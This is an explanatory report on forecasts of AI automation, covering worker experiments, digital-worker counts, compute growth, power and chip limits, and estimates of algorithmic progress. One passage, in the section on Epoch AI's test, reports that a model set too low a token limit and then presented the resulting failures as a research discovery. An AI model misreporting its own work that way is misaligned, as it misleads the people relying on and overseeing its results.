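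They tested the idea on computer vision, using 420 tasks in 263 occupations and a survey of 3,778 experts about how accurate the work must be. For individual companies, automation was worth the cost for only about 11 percent of the pay for these tasks, and most of the savings came from partial automation. When one supplier could spread the cost of a system over the whole economy, the share rose sharply, and companies typically automated most of each task they adopted AI for.

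The study covers only one type of AI. Most companies buy language models from a few large suppliers, so the economy-wide result may be the better guide to those models. Still, if costs rise with accuracy, that would change what the curves mean. AI would start saving labor on a task before it could do the whole task, and the last few percent of each task could take far more compute than the rest.

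### Experiments with professionals

The curves relate compute to the share of tasks AI can do, and no experiment has measured that whole relationship. The closest is *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), which measured how training compute affects the speed and quality of professional work.

More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers took part, most recruited online. Screening excluded about 90 percent of applicants, and 79 percent of those who remained had at least three years of experience. Each participant received either no AI or one of 13 language models, at random. They did tasks from their own profession, such as revising a financial report, evaluating contracts with suppliers or analyzing a statistical test. A task took 26 minutes on average and paid $15, or $30 if experienced professionals rated the result at least 5 out of 7.

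Access to any of the models raised basic earnings per minute by 81 percent, from $0.69 to $1.24, and the average grade by 0.6 points. Newer models helped more, with the time needed for a task falling by about 8 percent for each year of model progress.

The 8 percent figure may be slightly too high as a measure of progress between models. Merali assigned workers without AI to month zero, November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. If the regression includes those workers, part of the 8 percent reflects the difference between having AI and not having it.

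To separate compute from algorithms, Merali ran another regression with training compute in place of release date. Ten times as much physical compute reduced the time tasks took by about 6 percent. The models' compute grew roughly sixfold a year, which accounts for 4.8 percentage points of the total 8.3 percent yearly reduction. Merali attributes 56 percent of the gains to compute and 44 percent to algorithms, but the paper's discussion section gives 58 and 42, which match the yearly figures.

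The split between compute and algorithmic progress is very uncertain. The estimated effect of compute has a p-value of 0.31, which implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a time saving of about 16 percent per tenfold increase in compute to a time loss of about 6 percent, so compute could account for all of the gain or none of it. Larger models also tended to be newer, so the effect estimated from a regression on compute alone may include some of the progress in algorithms. The rest of the gain, which is counted as algorithmic progress, includes the effects of better training data and users' growing experience with AI.

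AI helped much less with agentic tasks, which require several steps with outside tools, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Total earnings, including bonuses, rose by $1.58 a minute on other tasks but only $0.34 on agentic ones. Each year of progress cut the time for other tasks by 10.7 percent and for agentic tasks by 4.8 percent. Neither agentic result is statistically distinguishable from zero. But participants used a plain chat window with few tools, so the experiment shows little about the agents of 2026, which can operate software themselves.

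The results on quality are more relevant to automation. Merali also had the models do the non-agentic tasks alone. The models' grades rose by about half a point with each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than 6 points, compared with 3.5 for people without AI. People who used AI averaged about 4.3 no matter which model they had, so they improved the work of weak models but made the work of the strongest ones worse.

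Time savings for assisted workers are a poor guide to what AI could do alone, because a person who has to read the assignment and check the answer still needs time even if the model's work is perfect. At 6 percent per tenfold increase in compute, the 10,000-fold increase that takes AI from 20 to 100 percent of tasks in Davidson's model would shorten an assisted worker's task by only about 23 percent.

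### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The best models in these experiments outscored professionals on self-contained tasks of about half an hour. Real jobs are messier, and Epoch AI tested models on some of its own work. In *The Epoch Brief* of October 23, 2026, Mantell and Stewart describe that month's round. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders applied Epoch AI's standards for its own employees, and a score of 100 percent meant that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

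The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that this doesn't mean AI is 65 percent of the way to automating the work. The models may have met the easier requirements, and every one of these results would have been sent back if a human employee had submitted it. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22 percent of its test runs could not produce an answer. It then presented those failures as a discovery about the tested models.

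*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

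If the two rounds are comparable, Fable's average rose by 17 points without any more tasks reaching the standard. Progress on this work could therefore look slow for some time and then speed up as several tasks reach the standard together. The curves show no such jumps, but they average over the whole economy, where small jumps at many employers could still add up to a smooth curve.

The test also tends to understate automation. Epoch AI removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unable to do the job.

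### Testing the curves

The experiments best support the assumption that more compute steadily improves a model's work. Merali found this for models working alone on short tasks, measuring physical rather than effective compute. The best models already scored within a point of the maximum grade, so testing whether the trend continues would require harder tasks.

Epoch AI's test is relevant to the next step, from better work to automated work. The curves give very different predictions for 2026. On Davidson's original curve, GPT-6 Astra's 8e28 effective FLOP (in 2022 terms, assuming threefold annual progress) is too little to automate anything. On the updated curve, it is enough to automate about 30 percent of AI research tasks. Under *GATE*'s default settings, it automates nothing beyond the 10 percent that machines could do at the start of 2025.

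A model that fails nearly every task at a research organization looks closer to the low predictions than to 30 percent. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also gives early evidence that it can't. The update's most aggressive scenario, full automation by the end of 2026, has clearly failed. But Epoch AI's test can't rule out the updated curve. AI could automate 30 percent of AI research without being able to automate all of it, and Davidson's definition allows organizations up to a year to adapt their work to AI. The test also covers only one employer, and its average score doesn't weight tasks by pay.

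Epoch AI now leaves part of its chart work to Fable, although on the original curve a model of this size should not be able to automate any cognitive work. This is only weak evidence against the curve, because charts are a single easy task whose share of all pay may be close to zero.

Neither test measures the effective compute gap, which would require tracking the share of tasks automated as compute grows. The tests also can't show how much inference compute it takes to replace a larger training run, since neither varied the two systematically. Neither provides information about physical work, which *GATE* places on the same curve as office work.

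Researchers could begin to measure the gap before AI reaches 20 percent of tasks. On Davidson's curve, going from 5 to 20 percent takes about 27 times as much effective compute, which would take 16 months if effective compute grew 12-fold a year. Researchers would need a sample of tasks from the whole economy, weighted by pay, that still included the tasks AI had already mastered.

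## How many AI workers the available chips could run

The automation curves give the share of tasks that AI could do, but AI's effect on the economy also depends on how many copies can work at once. Suppose a model could do any office job, but running one copy at human speed took 1,000 H100s. In the fall of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running its models, enough for about 480 such workers, which is fewer people than many law firms employ. If the same model needed only one H100, OpenAI could have run about 480,000 copies.

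A *digital worker* is the amount of running AI that does as much of a task as one human worker. The number of digital workers is

digital workers = available inference compute / inference compute per digital worker

The count covers only tasks that the AI can do at all, since extra copies don't help with a task that every copy fails.

The chips that train a model can also run it. *Counting AGIs*, a forum post, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it. A company that has trained a model can therefore run copies without waiting for more chips, but chips that are running copies can't be used to train the next model.

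### Counting in tokens

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, measures both parts of this fraction in tokens. At realistic efficiency, OpenAI's 480,000 H100 equivalents could perform about 1e25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needed 1e11 to 6e11 FLOP per token, which implies roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined this range with a separate estimate of about 20 trillion, based on ChatGPT's traffic, to get a median of 19 trillion.

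It is much harder to say how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a model needs as many tokens as a person to do the same work, OpenAI's chips could have run 80 million digital workers. But in METR's tests, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a workday takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and the same chips could have run only 2.4 to 24 million digital workers.

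Epoch AI's overall median estimate was 7 million AI workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the same compute by Carlsmith's figure for the brain, 1e15 FLOP per second, gives about 100,000. The highest of these central figures is about 800 times the lowest, although the chips are the same.

### The estimate for 2027

A year later, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarized an Epoch AI estimate for the AI chips that manufacturers could build with the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027. The estimate counts agents instead of workers, where an agent is one continuously running session of a model like those behind the programming tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

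The estimate starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. A shortage of this memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can build. Epoch AI found that the four largest chip designers took more than 90 percent of the supply by value in 2025. Li and Bye convert the projected shipments into a number of GB300s, recent Nvidia chips that each carry about 288 gigabytes of this memory. They then multiply that number by how many agents one chip can serve.

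For models that anyone can download, testers can directly measure how many AI workers a system can run at once. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays real programming sessions of up to 200 turns, some with more than 100,000 tokens of accumulated text. The testers add sessions until the system misses a required speed. The slowest of the three speed levels requires 20 tokens per second and the first token within 10 seconds.

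In this benchmark, one GB300 running the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro served 57.5 agents at once, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. Li and Bye's total for that model is 1.9 billion agents, which implies about 33 million chips if they used the same benchmark result.

Epoch AI's research listing, *Economic impact of AI*, gives a total of 33 to 171 million agents for frontier models. With 33 million chips, that would be one to five agents per chip. These figures are less direct because outsiders can't run the benchmark on models that companies keep private. Claude Fable 5 is at the low end, with 30 to 60 million agents, according to *The Epoch Brief* of October 8, 2026.

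A GB300 is rated at about 1.5e16 FLOP per second with 4-bit numbers. A frontier agent that occupies a whole chip therefore takes up about 15 times Carlsmith's figure for the brain, while a DeepSeek agent takes up about a quarter of that figure. The agents perform fewer operations than this, because part of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle while the chip waits for data from memory.

The estimate assumes that every chip runs agents all the time. Epoch AI notes that chips enter service some time after shipment, and that some may never do so.

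### Agent-hours and worker-hours

An agent can run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so one agent can work as many hours as 4.2 employees. The 33 to 171 million frontier agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 720 million employees, and the DeepSeek agents would work as many hours as 8 billion employees. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers (people who mainly handle information), so even 33 million agents would work more hours than all of them combined.

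But the amount of usable work an agent produces in an hour of running time depends on its speed and the quality of its results. If an agent completes an hour's task in 15 minutes but only one result in four is usable, it produces about as much usable work per hour as a person, and someone still has to check which results to keep. Quality can also be too low for more running time to help. None of the six models in Epoch AI's November 2026 test met the test's standard for an employee.

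Agents can also be converted into workers by counting tokens instead of hours. An agent that wrote 20 tokens per second without pausing would produce 1.7 million a day. If it needed 0.8 to 8 million tokens to do a day of human work, as GPT-5 did, it would do the work of 0.2 to 2.2 people, compared with 4.2 when counting hours. The 33 to 171 million agents would then equal 7 to 370 million digital workers, or from 7 percent of the number of US knowledge workers to nearly four times that number.

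This calculation is rough. Newer models may need fewer tokens, and agents often run faster than 20 tokens per second but pause to wait for the programs they call to finish. The token counts also come from software tasks, so they may not apply well to other office work.

### Growth in capacity and the falling price of performance

The capacity to run agents is growing faster than raw computing power. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

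Memory explains much of the difference. To write each token, a chip must read the model's parameters and the record of the session from memory, so faster memory lets it serve more agents even at the same arithmetic speed. In the Artificial Analysis benchmark, a GB300 served 41 times as many agents as an older H200, although its rated speed is less than eight times the H200's. Tuning may explain part of this gap, because Nvidia set up the GB300 for the test and Artificial Analysis set up the H200.

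Better models also reduce the compute needed for a given result. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the cost of a fixed level of performance had fallen about 47 percent per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The study used five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill. According to the study, AI is getting cheaper 4 times as fast as DNA sequencing did and 18 times as fast as lithium batteries did.

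The rate depends heavily on what researchers measure. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) gave a range of 9- to 900-fold a year across benchmarks and levels of performance. Benchmarks may also overstate what the cheaper, smaller models can do in ordinary work.

We can't multiply the 13-fold fall in price by the 4.6-fold growth in capacity to find how many more agents of a given ability the world can run each year. The price already reflects better chips, so multiplying the two would count them twice. Prices also fall when companies accept smaller profits, which doesn't add any agents.

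### Whether the best performance gets cheaper

All of these rates are for a fixed level of performance. The price of the best available model has no such clear trend. OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens in 2025. By May 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 performed about as well for $4, but OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.5, cost about $30, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

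Earlier releases, by contrast, were cheaper than their predecessors. GPT-4o cost a sixth to a quarter as much per token as GPT-4 at launch, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost half as much as Claude 2. Token prices are also an imperfect measure, because a newer model may need fewer tokens for the same task.

Li and Bye's revenue figures suggest that a frontier agent costs about $50 per hour. They estimate that developers would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year by selling a fifth of the compute at current prices. The hourly figure assumes that this is a fifth of the compute that could run 30 to 60 million Claude Fable 5 agents. Epoch AI's 2025 article gave a software engineer's pay as $50 to $100 an hour, so such an agent would save money only if it worked faster than the engineer or needed little supervision.

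The implied revenue is also well above the $1 trillion a year that leading developers would reach by the end of 2027 if their revenue kept growing fivefold annually. Unless demand grows faster than that, developers will have to cut prices or leave some agents without paying customers.

### Harder tasks use more compute

Epoch AI notes that as a given task gets cheaper, users move on to harder ones, and that models can do these harder tasks largely because they have learned to make good use of longer outputs. An agent that works for hours also accumulates instructions, files and earlier results that it must keep in context.

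The longer a session gets, the more data the chip must read from memory to generate each token. The chip can read the model's parameters once to serve many sessions at the same time, but it must read each session's own record, called the key-value cache, separately. For Kimi K2.6, this record takes up about 0.28 gigabytes at 8,000 tokens and would take up about 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, long conversations use so much high-bandwidth memory that operators have to move part of the record to other kinds of memory.

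Epoch AI calculated how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce running Kimi K2.6, with 1,000 output tokens per request. These chips provided about 40 percent of all AI computing power at the end of 2025.

| Input per request | Output tokens per second, all chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Making the input 16 times as long reduces total output by a factor of 40. Typical requests in agentic programming have about 25,000 tokens of input, and long sessions can reach several hundred thousand.

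The same article projected that capacity for a model of fixed size would grow 3.4-fold a year, while token use was growing about tenfold. Software engineers who used AI daily would alone need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second if each used as much as engineers at Apple or employees at Meta reportedly did. The upper figure is eight times what the chips could supply at the longest input length.

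Epoch AI concluded that tokens from the largest models would probably become more expensive and that ordinary users would move to smaller ones. By May 2026, Anthropic had already reduced customers' usage limits during busy hours. But the growth figures cover both small and large models, so demand for the largest may be growing less than tenfold.

### How laboratories divide their chips

AI companies split their chips among training, research and serving customers. In a 2025 article based on press reports, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents and used 44 percent of them for inference and the other 56 percent for training and experiments.

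Spending figures also suggest that most of OpenAI's compute went to research. OpenAI projected $9 billion for research compute in 2025, which is about 70 percent of its total compute spending of about $13 billion in mid-2025. However, the two figures may cover different periods and costs.

Frontier developers also have only part of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025. Google owns many chips, but Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) notes that much of its compute is unavailable to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, because Google rents it out or uses it for other purposes.

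The table applies several shares to the estimate for 2027 and counts each agent as working the hours of 4.2 full-time employees. The 20 percent is the share that Li and Bye assume goes to inference that earns revenue, an assumption they call conservative. The last column assumes that the three companies have 25 percent of the world's chips and use 44 percent of those for inference, or 11 percent of the total.

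| Agents | All chips | 44 percent | 20 percent | 11 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, low estimate (33 million) | 140 million | 61 million | 28 million | 15 million |
| Frontier, high estimate (171 million) | 720 million | 320 million | 140 million | 79 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.9 billion) | 8 billion | 3.5 billion | 1.6 billion | 880 million |

With 11 percent of the chips, frontier agents would provide fewer hours of work than the 100 million US knowledge workers, even under the high estimate. The 2025 shares may be too low for 2027 because frontier developers are expanding quickly. The shares also leave out frontier models from other companies, such as Google.

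Research and inference may also become harder to separate, because agents can do research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 percent of its compute. It also projected that companies would devote a growing share of their compute to automating research. Agents doing this research use inference compute without serving customers, so a developer could run many more of them while selling little additional labor to the rest of the economy.

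## How fast effective compute is growing and what limits it

Growth in compute affects both how many digital workers there are and what each can do. A training run's effective compute grows with the four factors introduced earlier: spending, FLOP per dollar, the run's share of compute and algorithmic efficiency.

Growth in spending and in performance per dollar roughly accounts for the growth of physical compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, the cost of frontier training runs has been rising 3.5-fold a year, and the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates give 5.2-fold annual growth. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold.

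| Factor | Latest estimate of annual growth | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on a frontier run | 3.5-fold | Includes the cost of longer runs |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.49-fold | In constant 2025 dollars |
| Length of runs | about 1.7-fold | Already part of spending |
| Share of compute given to the run | no known trend | Less than half of research compute |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10-fold (2- to 50-fold) | Includes better data and training after the main run |

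If algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, effective compute grows about 50-fold a year. The interval for algorithmic progress runs from 2-fold to 50-fold, which gives growth in effective compute of 10-fold to 260-fold. Nearly all of the uncertainty in this growth comes from algorithmic progress.

A developer can put more compute into a training run by using more chips or by using them for longer. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. If that means a third on a logarithmic scale, longer runs account for a factor of 1.7 in the fivefold growth, and compute would have grown 2.9-fold without them. Runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer who trains for more than about a year ends up with outdated methods. Epoch AI warns that compute growth could slow after 2027 for this reason, unless developers add chips faster.

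The share of compute given to the final run also has a limit. Epoch AI found that final runs took a minority of research compute at OpenAI in 2024 and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. A developer could therefore enlarge one run severalfold by cutting back on experiments, but could not repeat this every year. Similarly, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep increasing reinforcement learning compute at the rate at the time for only one or two more years.

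The fivefold trend may overstate recent growth. Training compute grew about 50-fold in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, or about threefold a year, though the compute figures for both models are outside estimates.

### The largest run and all the chips sold

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but Epoch AI notes that these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

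Frontier developers' compute can grow faster than the world's total if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. A simple illustration in the article assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined share of 20 percent. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share reaches about 80 percent within five years. If the world's stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, their share reaches that level in three years.

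After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the total. Fourfold annual growth would then require world spending on AI chips to grow about 2.7-fold a year, because the compute each dollar buys grows only 1.49-fold a year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts AI capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for 2026, some of it for leases and power contracts. If spending reached $1 trillion in 2027 and then grew 2.7-fold a year, it would exceed $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the economy dramatically.

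### Four limits on a training run in 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. The largest runs then used about 5e25 FLOP, and six more years of that growth would bring them to 2e29. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow, assuming a run lasts two to nine months. All figures are in physical FLOP, with no allowance for better algorithms.

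| Limit | Supply available by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power, linked US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chip production | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents for training | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Delays between chips | | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Its calculation starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 4e25 FLOP to train on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so it rises only about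 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts.

To estimate the power supply, Epoch AI assumed that US data center capacity would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030 and that uses other than AI would take 60 of the 90. If the company with the most capacity held a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and used 80 percent of its share for one run, that run would have about 8 gigawatts. Building more power plants looked affordable, at around 40 percent of the cost of the chips. The grid was a harder problem, because new transmission lines take about ten years and new plants had recently waited about five years for a connection.

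Chip production depended mainly on high-bandwidth memory and on advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year. Its median projection was that 100 million H100 equivalents would be available for a single training run, enough for 9e29 FLOP.

The data limit can be calculated from the Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. The indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text. At that ratio, a model trained on all of it once would have 25 trillion parameters, and training it would take 6 × 2.5e13 × 5e14, or about 8e28 FLOP. A run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that images and video could add the equivalent of another 400 trillion, and developers can also train on the same data several times. But nobody knew how much a model would learn about reasoning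 from video, and the low end of the data estimate is too small for a run of 2e29 FLOP.

Developers can also have models write training data. Epoch AI calculated that producing this synthetic data might take about as much compute as training on it, which would double the compute a run needs. Synthetic data works best where a program can check the results, as in mathematics and coding. Elsewhere, models trained too heavily on the output of other models may stop improving or get worse. The growth of reinforcement learning since 2024 has eased the data limit somewhat, because models generate the text they learn from during reinforcement learning. If half the compute in a 2e29 FLOP run went to reinforcement learning, pretraining would need about 580 trillion tokens instead of 820 trillion.

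The last limit comes from the time chips spend waiting for one another. A model processes its training data in batches and updates its parameters after each one. Every batch must pass through the model's layers in order, and the chips have to exchange results at each layer. Adding chips doesn't remove these delays. Larger batches reduce the number of updates, but beyond a certain size the model learns little more from them. Even the low estimate for this limit is 15 times larger than a 2e29 FLOP training run.

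### The forecast compared with what companies have built

The forecast has held up well so far. Fourfold annual growth from 5e25 FLOP in 2024 gives 8e26 in 2026, and GPT-6 Astra took nearly 1e27. To reach 2e29 in 2030, the largest run would now have to grow about 3.8-fold a year. If it grew only as fast as chip sales, at 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 4e28 by then, and at fivefold it would reach 6e29.

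Power for AI has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. It forecast that the company with the most capacity would have about 10 gigawatts in 2030. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and internally expects to reach the low double digits in 2027, though this includes the power for serving customers.

The chip forecast has been accurate as well. Epoch AI expected new generations of chips to raise speed by 44 percent per year. Combined with 30 to 100 percent more chips each year, that implies computing power would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold annually. The actual rate of 2.5-fold is within that range. Epoch AI later confirmed that packaging and high-bandwidth memory did limit production in 2025.

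The forecast was too optimistic about how many of the world's chips a single run could use. Epoch AI's best guess was 26 percent, but at the end of 2025 all of OpenAI's compute, including what served its customers, was only 10 to 15 percent of the compute operating worldwide. But a 2e29 FLOP run would need far less than a quarter of the chips that will exist. If the chips work at the same fraction of their rated speed as in Grok 4's training, the run would occupy about 15 million H100 equivalents for nine months. The world had bought about 20 million by the end of 2025. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026 and spending then stays flat, so that only the gain in FLOP per dollar adds to each year's sales, the total will reach roughly 290 million by the end of 2029, and the run would need about 5 percent of them.

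Using the chips would also be affordable. At Grok 4's price of 1e18 FLOP per dollar, 2e29 FLOP would cost $200 billion, but if FLOP per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year, the cost would fall to about $27 billion after five years. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Buying the cluster would cost much more than using it for nine months, and Epoch AI estimated the price in 2024 at hundreds of billions of dollars.

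Putting that many chips in one place is harder. The largest data center in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, which could perform about 2e28 FLOP if all of them worked on one run for nine months. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100 equivalents planned for January 2028, could perform about 5e28 FLOP in nine months.

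The computing power of the largest site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. If that growth continues after Hyperion, one site will have 15 million H100 equivalents in early 2029, and a nine-month training run there could finish around the end of that year. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so construction would have to begin around the start of 2027. Developers could instead link several campuses, but so far they have demonstrated this only for runs smaller than the largest ones.

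Plans for individual sites change quickly. In December 2025, Lee expected Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site to be able to carry out 225 GPT-4-size training runs per month by the end of 2027, more than ten times the record at the time. Epoch AI later listed the site at only 890,000 H100 equivalents in February 2027 and expected other sites to hold the record at the end of that year.

### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

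To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers need each model's training compute, its release date and a score for its abilities. One method is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and draw a line through them. The slope shows how fast the compute needed for that score is falling. The other method is to fit a formula that relates compute, date and ability across many models.

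The first method can give absurd results when there are few models to compare and their compute figures are uncertain. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that a fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. The second method avoids such jumps but depends on its assumptions. One influential version assumed that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. A critic of that assumption calculated that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

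The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is threefold a year. It covers models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only pretraining. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, applied the line-drawing method to models from 2023 to 2025 and also counted training after pretraining. Each score gave a different slope. The median was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold, so the choice of average alone changes the result by a factor of nearly four.

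### Why the estimates differ so much

MIRI measured how quickly other developers can match an ability that some model already has. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because developers can train a small model on the answers of a larger "teacher" model, a technique called *distillation*. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. That 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Researchers also can't use distillation to estimate how much compute a new level of ability will take, because it requires a teacher already at that level.

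Estimates that include reinforcement learning and other late stages of training are also higher. Early reasoning models needed roughly a tenth as much compute to reach the same scores on some science and mathematics tests. If this was largely a one-time gain, an estimate that covers only the two years when it happened will overstate the long-run rate.

Some of the measured progress may come from larger training runs instead of new ideas. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) ran the experiments described earlier in which the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. According to Epoch AI, they traced most of the total gain to two changes: the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla study's better split between parameters and data. Both help more in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated a total gain of 2.23-fold a year at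 1e23 FLOP.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, explains the problem with a hypothetical case. Suppose developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then, until 2025, only make their training runs larger. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold as the runs grow, the usual method will measure tenfold algorithmic progress, although nobody has improved an algorithm since 2018.

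The essay guesses that, apart from the transformer and the settings that make it work well, improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 total less than a factor of ten, or about 1.3-fold a year. Critics later faulted Cotra for using about the same rate. The essay tests its account on nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, about a 600th of what GPT-2 cost. It suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6 to this saving, better learning algorithms 5, better use of the chips 2.5 and better data 8. The author has no experience training language models and offers these factors only as a plausible split.

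The factor of 2.5 shows how easily forecasters can count the same gain twice. Suppose a company's chips do useful work 60 percent of the time. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become congested, and the figure drops to 40 percent until engineers restore it to 60. The company could call this recovery a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But better use of the chips already shows up as more FLOP performed per dollar, so a forecaster who also counts it as algorithmic efficiency will overstate effective compute. According to the essay, such double counting probably inflates the estimate of about fourfold a year that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave in 2025.

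### One training run at four rates

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress can determine whether a model has already met a compute requirement. In the 2025 update of Davidson's model, automating all cognitive tasks requires 2e32 effective FLOP, relative to 2022 algorithms. GPT-6 Astra's training run used nearly 1e27 physical FLOP in 2026, so converting that figure to 2022 terms means accounting for four years of algorithmic progress.

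| Annual algorithmic progress | Gain in four years | Astra's effective FLOP, in 2022 terms | Compared with 2e32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold | 25 | 2.5e28 | 8,000 times too small |
| 3-fold | 81 | 8e28 | 2,500 times too small |
| 16-fold | 66,000 | 6.6e31 | 3 times too small |
| 60-fold | 13 million | 1.3e34 | 65 times larger |

If growth were 60-fold a year, GPT-6 Astra should be able to do all cognitive work, which it plainly can't. Either the estimated requirement is too low or, more likely, the 60-fold rate doesn't apply to frontier models because it was measured on models that were catching up. The update estimated that late-2024 models had 1e27 effective FLOP in 2022 terms, so it can't be combined with a rate that implies they had far more.

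The catch-up rate is the right one for predicting when a smaller developer could match GPT-6 Astra. A developer using 1e25 FLOP for its training run, a hundredth of Astra's compute, could match it after about 13 months at a rate of 60-fold a year, 20 months at 16-fold and just over four years at 3-fold.

### Why slower compute growth might slow algorithmic progress

Researchers need compute to find better algorithms, but most forecasts multiply growth in physical compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency as if the two were independent. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale, so a developer has to test them in fairly large experiments. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that developers want to be sure of their algorithms before they commit to a long and expensive run.

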